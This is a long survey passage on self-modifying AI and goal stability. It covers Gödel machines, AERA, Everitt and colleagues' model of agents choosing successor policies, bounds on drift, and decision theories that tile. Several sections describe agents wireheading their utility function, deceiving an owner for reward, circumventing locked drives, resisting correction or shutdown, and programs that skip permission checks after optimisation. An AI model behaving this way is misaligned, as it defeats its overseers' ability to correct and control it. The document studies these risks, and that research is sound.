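Muehlhauser (2013), *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, is an interview with a researcher in Schmidhuber's group who worked on building a Gödel machine. By then, Steunebrink had written a programming system named Sleight, in which running code can read and change its own source code, its variables and the record of which routines are in progress. Sleight divides its work into tiny blocks and can pause between any two of them. On an ordinary desktop computer, this gave a program about 50 million chances per second to inspect itself.

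Steunebrink considered that part of the problem solved, but he was still encoding the rules by which Sleight executes programs, so that a program running on it could reason about them. He didn't yet know how well existing theorem provers would handle proofs about running code that included the prover itself. He also named Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle. In 2013, then, there was a platform for a Gödel machine but no working searcher that improved it.

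The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes the Gödel machine as a theoretical endpoint, proposed decades before any system could plausibly attempt it. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a more recent coding agent, is named after it but relies on tests rather than proofs.

The work on Sleight shows that a program editing itself in place may change its own memory by reading it. In Schmidhuber's example, the instruction pointer (the number that identifies the next instruction to run) changes many times before the program has finished reading it. He suggests that the hardware could regularly save a copy of such values for the program to read. Sleight pauses whatever the program is inspecting by default. A separate successor that isn't running yet is already static, as most methods of automated reasoning assume their subject to be.

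Steunebrink thought both routes had dangers. A program that edits itself badly may disable itself and be unable to recover. A parent that builds a separate successor may find that the successor is flawed but too powerful to halt, or that halting it would be unethical.

### Small changes that experience can reverse

Schmidhuber had earlier worked on self-modifying programs that didn't need proofs. His *success-story algorithm* periodically reviewed a program's changes to itself and undid those that had not increased the rate of reward. He considered the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory. Steunebrink worked on a Gödel machine and, at the same time, on a system that learns from experience which of its changes to keep.

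*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes AERA, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture. AERA starts from a small amount of hand-written code, the *seed*, and writes most of the rest of its program as it works. It adds and removes *models*, which are rules of the form "if A happens, B follows". It runs a model forwards to predict B when it detects A, and backwards to make A a subgoal when B is a goal. A running system may have thousands of models, which together do its predicting and planning. Nivel and colleagues keep the models small so that adding or replacing one disturbs as little of the system as possible.

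In one example, a system's goal is to reach Reykjavik University by bus. Its model predicts that any bus will get there, whatever its colour, line number or licence plate. The system then observes that two yellow buses on line 19 go to the university, while a yellow bus on line 14 and another on line 15 don't. The two buses that go there differ only in their licence plates, so the system adds a general condition that the model applies to yellow buses on line 19 with any plate. For a while it also keeps the conditions for the two particular plates, but discards them if they predict worse than the general one or go unused.

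AERA rates every model by its record:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{correct predictions}}{\text{all predictions} + 1}$$

The 1 in the denominator lowers a model's score most when the model has made few predictions. A model that got its only prediction right scores 0.5, and one that got all nine of its predictions right scores 0.9. If a model's score falls below a first threshold, AERA phases the model out. The model keeps making predictions, but the regular models don't use them, and it returns to normal service if its score recovers. If the score falls below a second, lower threshold, AERA deletes the model.

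A model's success rate changes slowly when its record is long. Suppose the first threshold is 0.5 and a model has been right 900 times out of 1,000. If the world changes and the model is wrong from then on, it takes 800 failures for its success rate to fall to the threshold. With a record of 9 out of 10, it takes eight. AERA therefore decides whether to phase a model in or out as if the model had only a fixed number of past trials.

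Before AERA commits to a subgoal, it uses its models to simulate what would follow and checks for conflicts with its other goals, as far as time allows. This tests the planned action rather than the models, and the simulation's accuracy depends on theirs. AERA tests a new model by how well it predicts once it is running.

Steunebrink (2017) later condensed the approach into five requirements in a talk, *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, which has the same title as the AERA report. Changes should be fine-grained, additive, tentative, rated over time and revertible. The system then needs no proof about a change in advance, because the change's later record provides a "backward-looking" proof.

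Nivel and colleagues report that a prototype learned to hold real-time dialogue with people, using more than one channel of communication, by observing such dialogue as it happened. This is evidence that a program can build a complex skill from many small additions to itself. It is much weaker evidence about goal stability, since learning to hold a conversation puts little pressure on a system's goals to change.

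### Why they gave up proof as the gate

Schmidhuber also co-wrote the clearest case against relying on proof, *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (2016), with Steunebrink and Thórisson. They describe a class of systems called *experience-based AI*, with AERA as the proof of concept. They object that researchers on self-improvement usually start with an agent and a finished proposal for changing it, then ask whether the agent can prove the proposal safe, without addressing where good proposals come from. Finding candidates is much easier if changes are small and the system can undo them.

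Their other objection is that people don't have the wisdom to write down a flawless utility function, so a system that proves its changes correct might perfectly optimise itself for a flawed one. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Steunebrink added that designers can't accurately describe a complex environment or foresee which environments a system will end up in. If the axioms describe the environment inaccurately, a proof based on them may have no bearing on what happens.

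The objection about flawed axioms is strong. The objection about flawed goals also applies to AERA, because its designers have to supply its top-level goals, called *drives*. But AERA grows slowly, so its teachers may notice a mistake and correct it while they still can, whereas a Gödel machine could replace itself entirely at the first rewrite.

Experience-based testing may catch a mistake only after it has done damage, as the registers example shows. A Gödel machine with sound axioms would never write 3 and 5, but it might also never write anything else. An experience-based system might write them, lose the 1,000 dollars, and only then delete the model that suggested it. Deleting the model restores the program but doesn't recover the money, so the method suits small, frequent mistakes and gives little protection against irreversible ones.

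The two designs also verify different things. The target theorem covers the whole future of a rewritten program, including every later rewrite. AERA rates each model on how well it has predicted so far, but an accurate model can still be used in a bad plan. The ratings also don't compare the whole system with the version originally deployed, so a series of individually reliable additions could change how it behaves.

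Nivel and colleagues keep AERA's goal in place by locking the management of its motivations against rewriting, because a change there might let the system escape the limits its designers set. This makes AERA a hard-wired design, but the meaning of the locked text still depends on other code. The system can't observe a drive such as "keep operating successfully", so the programmers write a model that links it to an observable event, such as a reward from the owner. The system then uses its learned models to find ways to bring that event about. If it found that deceiving the owner also produced the reward, it would count this as success, without any change to the text of the drive.

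Steunebrink and his co-authors concede that although the lock keeps the system from deleting a drive, careful programming can't stop the system from getting around one, for instance by operating on its own hardware. They want teachers to test throughout the system's growth whether it understands and values its constraints. Steunebrink says its values have to be stable before it becomes able to stop someone from pressing the off switch, by force or persuasion. The teachers would therefore have to judge from tests on a weaker system how a much stronger one will behave, and they may no longer be able to reverse a mistake they discover after that point.

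## Agents that choose their own next policy

Everitt and colleagues ask how an agent would modify itself if it could calculate the expected utility of every possible change. Their approach relies on neither proofs nor track records. In their model, each action includes choosing the program that acts next, so every step is a handover.

At step $t$ the agent has a *history*, the list of everything it has done and observed so far. A *policy* is a complete rule for acting, which assigns an action to every possible history. Each action has two parts:

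$$a_t = (w_t,\; \pi_{t+1})$$

The *world action* $w_t$ affects the surroundings, as a chess move does. The other part, $\pi_{t+1}$, is the policy that will choose the action at step $t+1$. An agent stays as it is by naming its present policy again.

In this model, a one-line patch and a completely new program are the same kind of change, since each replaces the agent's policy with a different one. An accident can also change the policy, and Everitt and colleagues mention a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its own computer. Ordinary learning doesn't count as a modification, because a policy already specifies how the agent will act after every possible history, including whatever it learns.

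In a second version of the model, the action names the next utility function, $u_{t+1}$, and the agent then does whatever is best by that function. This allows just as many changes of behaviour as choosing the next policy directly, because a function that gives 1 for doing what some policy would do, and 0 for anything else, makes that policy the best one.

The agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A *discount factor* γ, also between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, so the next reward counts γ times as much as the current one, the one after that γ² times as much, and so on. The discounted total is therefore at most 1 + γ + γ² + …, or $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 if γ is 0.9.

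### Three ways to score the future

In the main example, an agent plays chess through a text interface. After each move, it receives a reward that depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. A bug in the interface lets the agent submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether the agent uses the command depends on how it scores the future, and Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent that score it differently.

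- The *hedonistic* agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step.
- The *ignorant* agent scores the future by its present utility function, but assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions whatever it does to itself.
- The *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but it takes into account what the policy it installs would actually do.

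Let $h'$ be the history after the next action and observation. The three scores for an action are then

$$\begin{aligned}
Q_{\text{hedonistic}} &= E\big[\,u_{t+1}(h') + \gamma\, V^{\pi}(h')\,\big]\\
Q_{\text{ignorant}} &= E\big[\,u_{t}(h') + \gamma\, V^{\pi}(h')\,\big]\\
Q_{\text{realistic}} &= E\big[\,u_{t}(h') + \gamma\, V^{\pi_{t+1}}(h')\,\big]
\end{aligned}$$

$E$ is the average over what the agent might observe next. $V$ is the value of everything after that, scored the same way as the first term. The small letter on $V$ shows whether the agent expects to be following its present policy $\pi$ or the new one, $\pi_{t+1}$.

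As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose γ is 0.9 and the chess agent earns an average of 0.6 per step when it plays properly, for a discounted total of 6. If it submits the command along with a good move, it still earns 0.6 for that move. From then on, every position is worth 1 by its new utility function, so it has no reason to prefer one move to another. Its careless play earns 0.1 per step in chess rewards, for a discounted total of 1. The command is therefore worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.5, by the original utility function.

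| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of using the command | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | uses the command |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | refuses |

The hedonistic agent counts the easy rewards of its new function as real gains, even if it foresees how badly it will then play, because it judges the future by that function instead of by how well it plays chess. Everitt and colleagues prove that switching to a function that always returns 1 is optimal for such an agent in every situation. In the worst case, the agent then cares only about surviving to keep collecting the maximum reward, which could make it hard to stop. Alternatively, it might not care whether anyone shuts it down.

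The ignorant agent aims to win at chess and has no incentive to change itself. It may still damage itself by accident, because it does not distinguish between a world action that leaves its chess program alone and an otherwise identical one that overwrites the program. Designers who assume that an agent's actions can affect only its surroundings will typically build an ignorant agent.

### Why every later policy does as well as the first

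For the realistic agent, Everitt and colleagues turn Omohundro's argument for goal preservation into a theorem. If the first policy, $\pi_1$, is optimal by the realistic score, then at every later step, after any observations the agent has made along the way,

$$Q_1(h, \pi_t(h)) = Q_1(h, \pi_1(h))$$

where $Q_1$ is the realistic score by the original utility function. Whichever policy is in charge by then, its choice is worth exactly as much as the choice the first policy would have made.

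Suppose the chess agent considers a successor that would play as well as the first policy except after one reply from the opponent, where it would play worse. In the model, the agent must give every possible observation a positive probability, so installing the first policy has a higher expected value, and an optimal agent won't install the flawed successor. The successor it does install is therefore optimal too, and the same argument applies to that successor's own choice.

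In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) had already proved a weaker result, that an agent which modifies itself only for a strict gain will never change its utility function. This result depends on how the agent breaks ties, and Everitt and colleagues point out that it holds even for an ignorant agent, which sees no gain in changing. Their own theorem covers every optimal realistic agent, however it breaks ties. Such an agent may still modify itself in ways that don't lower the score, for example to compute the same moves faster.

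This supports the naturalistic principle, since the theorem needs no separate rule for self-edits. Designers don't have to add a self-modification penalty that could also block useful changes to the agent. But the theorem assumes that neither the utility function nor the agent's beliefs about its surroundings depend on which policies it has installed. In the model, installing a policy uses no resources and affects the world only through that policy's later actions. A road-builder that uses half its stone to build a factory for successors doesn't fit this assumption.

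The agent must also know which policy each action would install. Like other expected-utility models, this one doesn't satisfy the Vingean principle. The Löbian obstacle doesn't arise, because the parent evaluates its successor's behaviour directly and doesn't need to trust the successor's reasoning. The theorem also takes the rule for ranking actions as given, though an agent could change that rule while keeping its goal.

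An agent that meets all these conditions can still act in ways its designers did not want. The chess agent would refuse to change its own utility function, but the theorem does not rule out the agent altering the chess program to send it high rewards for lost games. If the designers specified the wrong goal, the agent will resist correction. If they meant the goal to change as the agent learned more about what people want, the agent will try to replace itself with a version that has stopped learning. It may also remove a routine that makes it occasionally try unfamiliar actions, since these usually lower its expected utility.

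### What small imperfections do

In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Jakub Tětek, Marek Sklenka and Tomáš Gavenčiak use the same model to calculate how much value imperfect agents could lose in the worst case. An agent may choose actions slightly worse than the best, or it may choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, have slightly wrong beliefs about its surroundings, or discount the future too steeply. They find that the loss can grow over time only when the agent makes errors in choosing.

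Suppose again that γ is 0.9, so that the most an agent can earn is 10, and that the first policy's plan, including all the successors it leads to, is within ε = 0.01 of the best possible. Let δ be the value that the policy in charge at step $t$ loses from that step onward. From the first agent's point of view, this loss counts as only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$, because it lies $t-1$ steps in the future. The plan can therefore be within ε of the best as long as

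$$\delta \leq \min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

The permitted loss grows by about 11% per step. It is 0.01 at the start, about 0.2 at step 30 and 1.7 at step 50. By step 67 it reaches 10, the total that can be lost.

Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to this limit. Each version always installs the next one. With the numbers above, the first 66 versions earn 1 each and all later ones earn nothing. Judged from step 1, the agent loses slightly less than 0.01 by following the whole plan. Judged from step 67 by anyone who still has the original goal, the agent will never again do anything for that goal, although no version made an error that looked large at the time.

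A steeper discount speeds up the decline, because it makes late losses look smaller. If γ were 0.99 and the first plan fell short by the same share of the total, 0.1%, the permitted loss would not reach 100% until step 689. Designers who value the distant future as little as the discount implies lose only ε. But Tětek and colleagues think designers would probably discount because long-term planning takes too much computation, and would still want the agent to work properly at step 67.

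The comparison with agents that can't modify themselves depends on an assumption, because a single fixed policy could also contain an instruction to stop working at step 67. Tětek and colleagues assume that an agent without self-modification stays within ε of the best in every situation it reaches, presumably because the same nearly optimal procedure makes each new decision. An agent that modifies itself may have replaced that procedure. The agent without self-modification is protected because the original standard applies again at every step. A chain of successors could have the same protection if each version had to meet that standard when it took over.

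The other three imperfections don't get worse, because an agent that perfectly pursues a slightly wrong goal will install only successors that also pursue that goal perfectly. If its utility function is off by at most 0.01 per step, its estimate of any plan's total value is off by at most 0.1. It could overrate a poor plan by 0.1 and underrate the best plan by 0.1, so it could lose up to 0.2 out of 10. This limit is the same at step 1,000 as at step 1. If instead its beliefs give every event a probability within 0.01 of the correct one, it could lose up to about 1.65.

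A constant limit can still be large. Suppose the correct discount factor is 0.99 but the agent uses 0.9. It can choose either a reward of 1 per step for seven steps and then nothing, or nothing for seven steps and then a reward of 1 per step forever. With the agent's discount factor, the first option is worth about 5.2 and the second about 4.8, so it chooses the first. With the correct factor, they are worth about 6.8 and 93.2. The agent chooses a much worse option, but self-modification does not add to the loss.

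If an agent has all four imperfections, the four limits add up, and any error in choosing is enough to make the total grow. Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases and that actual agents may do much better. Their model limits the size of errors but assigns them no probabilities, and no human corrects the agent. They also leave open whether an agent that knew about its own errors would be more reluctant to modify itself. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) accordingly classes both papers as formal studies whose results depend on their assumptions. According to the survey, researchers still have to follow real systems over time to find out whether safety requirements survive repeated revisions.

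### A hundred small edits and one large replacement

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the way errors combine. One agent makes a hundred edits to itself, each changing its goal by 1%. Another builds a single successor that keeps 90% of the goal.

| Route | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 edits | each keeps 99% of what is left | 37% of the goal remains |
| 100 edits | each moves the goal by 1% in a random direction | typically about 10% away from the first goal |
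| 100 edits | every version must be within 1% of the first goal | at most 1% away |
| 1 replacement | keeps 90% | 10% lost |

In the first row, the losses compound until 37% of the goal remains, which matches the chance that a hundred handovers, each 99% reliable, all succeed. Those chains of handovers either keep the whole goal or lose it, whereas here every chain ends with a weakened goal. The agent that edits itself falls behind the single replacement at its eleventh edit. To keep 90% of the goal after a hundred edits, it could lose only about 0.1% each time.

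In the second row, the goal is a point in a space with many dimensions, one for each thing the agent might care about. Each edit moves the point 1 unit in a random direction. Independent moves partly cancel, and on average the squared distance from the start is the sum of the squared lengths of the moves. The typical distance after a hundred moves is therefore $\sqrt{100 \times 1^2}$, or 10 units. If all the moves went in the same direction, the distance would be 100 units.

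The assumption that errors point in random directions is probably too optimistic for an agent that chooses its own edits. If it selects edits for speed, many of them may neglect whichever part of the goal takes the most work. The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents that work on long tasks, calls independent errors a useful starting model that experiments haven't confirmed. It reports instead that a run either goes well or derails completely, and nobody can yet reliably predict which. If chains of self-edits behaved that way, an average of 37% could come from a mix of many agents that kept their whole goal and many that kept none of it.

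The comparison also leaves out how much each method improves the agent. If one replacement improves it as much as ten edits do, matching the hundred edits takes ten replacements. If each replacement keeps 90% of the goal, about 35% remains after all ten, so replacement has no real advantage over gradual self-editing when losses compound.

### The first goal or the last version

The limit in the third row of the table doesn't depend on the number of edits, because every version is compared with the same fixed goal. Measurement errors don't accumulate either. If each measurement could be wrong by half a percentage point, the last version might be 1.5% away from the first goal, whether it came after ten edits or ten thousand. If instead each version only had to be within 1% of the one before, the permitted drift could reach 100% after a hundred edits.

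The realistic agent checks its successor against its own current goal rather than the original one. For a perfect agent this makes no difference, because the current goal is still as good as the original. For an agent that makes small errors in choosing, checking each version against the original goal when it takes over would keep the loss within ε, provided the check also covers what that version's successors will do.

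In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) had a language model improve its own answers over repeated rounds, and measured the drift in each round against the initial model rather than the preceding one. Their score combines changes in meaning, vocabulary, format and the statistics of the text, so it measures how much the model's answers have changed and only indirectly whether its goal has changed.

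Not everyone wants the first goal to be permanent. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) considers two aims for an agent that changes itself. One is for its goals to settle down, which the paper studies using the contraction mapping theorem. The theorem shows that if a rule brings every pair of points closer together by at least some fixed factor, applying it repeatedly leads to a single resting point. For example, if the first edit moved the goal by 1% and each later edit moved it at most 90% as far as the one before, the total drift could never exceed 10%, and the goal would settle, though not necessarily where it started.

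The other aim is to let goals keep changing, but gradually. This limit compares each new version with recent ones, so it restricts how fast goals drift but not how far. In one variant, the standard for what counts as gradual also changes over time, so a late version might consider a change small that the first version would have considered enormous.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* calls for standards that people can test independently of whatever the system is revising, which favours a fixed reference. It also says the standards should distinguish unauthorised drift from changes that people have approved. A check against the original goal alone can't do this, because it rejects both.

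Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, ran experiments in which the requirements changed. Language models repeatedly edited small programs that have to check permissions before they act. The first program checked every time. An optimised version saved the result and checked again only when the user's access token had a new version number. This version passed all the tests and ran more efficiently. Then the researchers introduced permissions that depend on another person's permissions. If that person loses theirs, the user loses permission too, but the user's token doesn't change. The optimised program therefore went on acting without permission, while the first program remained correct.

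The researchers also kept archives of earlier programs with their test scores, which measured how well each program had met the earlier requirements. In 22 of 48 runs, selecting by these old scores kept an unsafe program in use although the archive contained a correct one. Rerunning the tests under the new rules led to a correct choice every time on the main set of tests, though separate tests still found a few errors. Comparing programs against a fixed goal is therefore useful only if the goal is applied to present conditions.

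Going back to the first program also often helped. For the same 42 failed programs, language models were more likely to restore safety when they edited the first program than when they edited the failed one, although the size of the advantage depended on the model. In another comparison, every new proposal sometimes failed its tests. Keeping the latest version then left the unsafe program running, while restoring the first program made the system safe again. This worked only because the first program still met the current rules. When a different change made every stored program incorrect, the only safe option was to pause until a new program passed.

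## Agents that keep their goal but change how they decide

An agent needs both a goal and a *decision theory*, a rule that turns its goal and beliefs into choices. Everitt and colleagues took this rule as given when they proved that an ideal agent's later policies do as well as its first. But a parent may have reason to build a successor with the same goal and a different decision theory.

### The successor of a causal decision theorist

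The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A clear box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if it expected the agent to take only that box. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) uses a version in which the predictor has been right in 99% of earlier cases.

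| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An *evidential decision theorist* takes one box because it treats its choice as evidence about the prediction. If it takes one box, the million is there with 99% probability, so it expects $990,000. If it takes both, it expects 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000, or $11,000.

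A *causal decision theorist* counts only what its choice causes, and the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty. If $q$ is the probability that the box holds the million, taking only that box is worth $1{,}000{,}000q$ dollars and taking both is worth $1{,}000{,}000q + 1{,}000$, so the causal decision theorist takes both whatever $q$ is. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) recounts that Nozick thought each of these arguments looked valid.

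Suppose a causal decision theorist learns at noon that a predictor will scan its program at one o'clock and offer it the boxes at two. The program it has at one o'clock will affect what the predictor puts in the box. By its own causal reasoning, handing over to a successor that takes one box is worth $990,000 and staying unchanged is worth $11,000, so it hands over. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) notes the oddity that the same agent would take both boxes if it faced them immediately.

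Parent and successor both want as much money as possible, so this is not a failure of goal stability. It also doesn't contradict the theorem of Everitt and colleagues, because in their model a newly installed policy affects the world only through the actions it later produces. In this case, the predictor reads the policy and reacts to it before the agent acts.

The successor still does badly on some versions of Newcomb's problem. Suppose another predictor scanned the parent at eleven. At noon the parent regards the contents of that predictor's box as settled, so it concludes that leaving the clear box behind would only lose the successor $1,000. It therefore builds a successor that takes one box if the predictor's scan came after noon and both boxes otherwise. A good predictor at eleven can foresee this and leaves its box empty. The successor then collects $1,000, whereas an agent that always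 took one box would probably have collected $1 million.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which the predictor relies on the agent's DNA at birth. A causal decision theorist would then see no point in becoming a one-boxer at any time in its life, however early.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) gives a similar example involving blackmail. A researcher has a damaging computer virus and a stolen copy of the agent's original source code. Before the researcher decides whether to release the virus and demand money, the agent can rewrite itself. If the original code would lead the agent to rewrite itself to refuse, the researcher can see this from the stolen copy and has no reason to attempt blackmail. But a causal decision theorist treats the copy as a separate object that its edits can't affect. It gives in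 to the blackmailer, and so would any successor it chose to build.

The agent can also lose money outright, not just miss a windfall. *Achilles Heels* describes a game in which a predictor puts −$1 in whichever of two boxes it expects the agent to pick, and $3 in the other. If the agent gives probability $p$ to the $3 being in box A, then it values box A at $4p - 1$ dollars and box B at $3 - 4p$. These add up to 2, so at least one box always looks worth a dollar or more. A causal decision theorist therefore keeps playing and loses a dollar every round. If it heard about the game the day before, it would build a successor that refuses to play.

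Causal decision theory therefore doesn't tile, and philosophers disagree about whether this counts against it. One reply is that the two theories answer different questions, because the best action in a situation may differ from the one the best policy prescribes. In *Coherent Care*, Demski attributes a view of this kind to Daniel Herrmann and William MacAskill and rejects it. He argues that many separate choices belong to one agent because they serve a common purpose, and that good advice shouldn't set them against each other.

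Whether taking both boxes is rational may not matter much for a theory of successors. Even if it is, the causal decision theorist will replace itself at noon, and anything its designers proved by assuming that it reasons causally will no longer apply after that.

### Trusting one's later beliefs

The noon handover would happen even if the parent fully trusted the successor's reasoning. Löb's theorem rules out full trust for agents that act on proofs. In a 2013 post, *Probabilistic Löb theorem*, Stuart Armstrong replaced proofs with probabilities and found that the usual derivation of the theorem no longer works.

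The probabilistic analogue of Löb's theorem would be that if an agent is certain of "if I give $\varphi$ at least 90%, then $\varphi$ is true", it must give $\varphi$ at least 90%. This fails for an agent that gives $\varphi$ 50% and has a fairly accurate idea of its own probabilities. The agent is certain that it gives $\varphi$ less than 90%, so it is certain that the "if" part is false and therefore that the whole conditional is true, yet it still gives $\varphi$ only 50%. A proof-based agent can't do the same, because proving that it has no proof of $\varphi$ would amount to proving its own consistency.

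This needs an agent with beliefs about its own beliefs, which can produce paradoxes. Consider the sentence "the agent gives this sentence less than 30%". If the agent gives it 29%, the sentence is true and the agent knows it; if it gives 30%, the sentence is false. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz showed in 2013 that a slightly blurred self-knowledge avoids the contradiction. They proved that a coherent assignment of probabilities exists in which, for all rational numbers $a$ and $b$,

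$$a < P(\varphi) < b \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; P\big(\text{"}a < P(\varphi) < b\text{"}\big) = 1.$$

The agent assigns the paradoxical sentence a probability of exactly 30%. It is certain that this probability lies between 29.99% and 30.01%, but uncertain which side of 30% it is on.

The blur also breaks Löb's proof, which uses a sentence $L$ roughly equivalent to "if I give this sentence a probability of at least 90%, then $\varphi$". An agent that gives $L$ a probability of 90% can be certain only that it gives $L$ more than, say, 89.9%. The condition in $L$ requires at least 90%, so the agent can't conclude $\varphi$. Commenters on Armstrong's post considered whether some other proof might work, and one pointed out that the assignment found by Christiano and colleagues is already a counterexample.

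According to *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?*, there is no Löbian obstacle to probabilistic self-trust. The absence of that obstacle isn't enough to make an agent trust itself. The existence proof gives no way to compute the probabilities, and *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the post that announced the result, warned that the obstacle would remain until someone had a computable version and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that used it.

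The computable version came in 2016 with *logical induction*, a framework by Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Soares and Jessica Taylor. It assigns probabilities to mathematical claims that the reasoner hasn't had time to settle, such as what a long computation will output. The probabilities work like market prices. Simple trading programs bet on the claims, and the reasoner adjusts its prices so that no efficiently computable trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

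One theorem about logical inductors concerns self-trust. Write $P_n$ for the reasoner's probabilities on day $n$ and let $m$ be a later day. Roughly, for large $n$,

$$P_n\big(\varphi \mid P_m(\varphi) > p\big) \gtrsim p.$$

The reasoner already gives $\varphi$ a probability of about 80% or more, assuming that it will later give $\varphi$ more than 80%. As the Vingean principle requires, it can do this without knowing what the later probability will be or how it will be calculated. The exact statement blurs the threshold $p$ (80% here), for the same reason that Christiano and colleagues had to blur self-knowledge. It also holds only in the limit, so it doesn't guarantee that the reasoner trusts itself by any particular day.

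An agent can trust its later self's beliefs without trusting its choices. At noon, a causal decision theorist may agree with everything its future self will believe at two o'clock and still want it to act differently. Exploration causes another difficulty. To evaluate an action it never takes, an agent needs sensible probabilities for what would follow, and a common way to get them is to act at random now and then. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* sketches a proof that an agent will not interfere with its later self, because that self will pick the best available option. The proof fails if the later self explores at random, because it then won't always pick the best option.

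### Deciding as if the coin were still in the air

Under Demski and colleagues' definition, one agent trusts another if it doesn't prefer to modify the other when given the opportunity. The two agents can be a program today and the same program tomorrow, a person and a machine, or a machine and the person who wants to switch it off. Trust is relative to a list of possible modifications, so an agent may trust its successor when it could only make crude changes and stop trusting it when better ones become available. Demski begins with an agent's trust in itself because that case is simpler, though already difficult, and he hopes it will help him learn when people can justifiably trust AI systems, according to MATS's *Abram Demski*.

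The decision theory they study is *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Vladimir Nesov's *counterfactual mugging* is an example of the problems it is meant to handle. Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads.

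Suppose the coin has landed heads. Paying now simply loses $10, and both causal and evidential decision theorists refuse. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(100) = 45$$

dollars, against nothing for a policy of refusing. An agent of either kind that heard about the game in time would therefore want to bind its later self to pay. The evidential decision theorist did well in Newcomb's problem, but it doesn't tile here.

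A UDT agent pays. It does what it would have wanted to commit itself to before it learned how the coin fell, so it has no need to make the commitment. Dai's earliest version, UDT 1.0, chooses the action $a$ in response to an observation $o$ by

$$\pi^*(o) = \operatorname*{argmax}_{a}\; E_p\big[u \mid \pi^*(o) = a\big].$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the agent's policy, $u$ is its utility, and argmax picks the action with the highest expected utility. The expectation uses $p$, the agent's *prior*, which is its beliefs before it observed anything. The agent uses the observation to identify which choice it is making, but doesn't update those beliefs.

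This version can fail to cooperate with itself. Someone asks the agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5, and a mixture pays nothing. If the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that its other choice is green, then pressing green is worth $2 on average and pressing red is worth $4, so it presses red. It reasons the same way both times and gets $5 instead of $10.

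Dai's later version, UDT 1.1, compares whole policies instead of single actions. Pressing green both times does better than every other policy, so the agent presses green. An agent that compares single actions would accept some loss to have its other choice fixed at green, so it wants to modify itself.

### Three theorems about leaving oneself alone

A theorem of this kind must assume that the world is fair, because no decision theory could tile in a world that punishes agents for tiling. A fair problem may penalise an agent for walking east, since the agent can walk somewhere else, but not for being written in C++ rather than Python. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* counts a problem as fair for UDT if the payoff depends on what the agent would do given any possible input, including inputs it never receives. Counterfactual mugging is fair by this standard.

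Demski and colleagues pair each self-modifying action with one that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unchanged. For a robot that can rewire itself with a soldering iron, the paired action is pretending to use the iron. Every policy that includes self-modification has an *effective policy*, in which the agent performs the paired action instead and then makes the choices that the modification would have forced on it. They assume that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility, and call this assumption *Policy Fairness*.

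By Theorem 1, a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself, provided Policy Fairness holds. A self-modifying policy achieves nothing that its effective policy doesn't, and the agent could have picked the effective policy instead. For example, a UDT agent that expects the predictor at one o'clock can decide at noon to take one box at two. An agent that uses causal decision theory has to rewrite itself to do the same, because it knows that otherwise it will choose again at two and take both boxes.

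"Never strictly prefers" allows ties, so the agent might still install a program that behaves badly in a situation to which the agent's prior assigns zero probability.

Demski and colleagues don't find the theorem very satisfying. A single calculation selects every choice the agent will ever make, so there is no later decider for an earlier one to trust. No capable agent could think through every situation in advance, and the theorem doesn't satisfy the Vingean principle.

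Theorem 2, which is proved by contradiction, concerns UDT 1.0, an agent that makes its choices one at a time. The theorem assumes Policy Fairness and *Policy Coordination*. Under Policy Coordination, if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent must judge each action in it to be at least as good as the corresponding action in its own policy.

1. Suppose that in some situation the agent strictly prefers a self-modification to every ordinary action. Its policy then includes that modification.
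2. By Policy Fairness, the effective policy is as good as this policy.
3. By Policy Coordination, each action in the effective policy is at least as good as the corresponding action in the original.
4. In the situation from step 1, the effective policy takes an ordinary action. So an ordinary action is at least as good as the modification after all.

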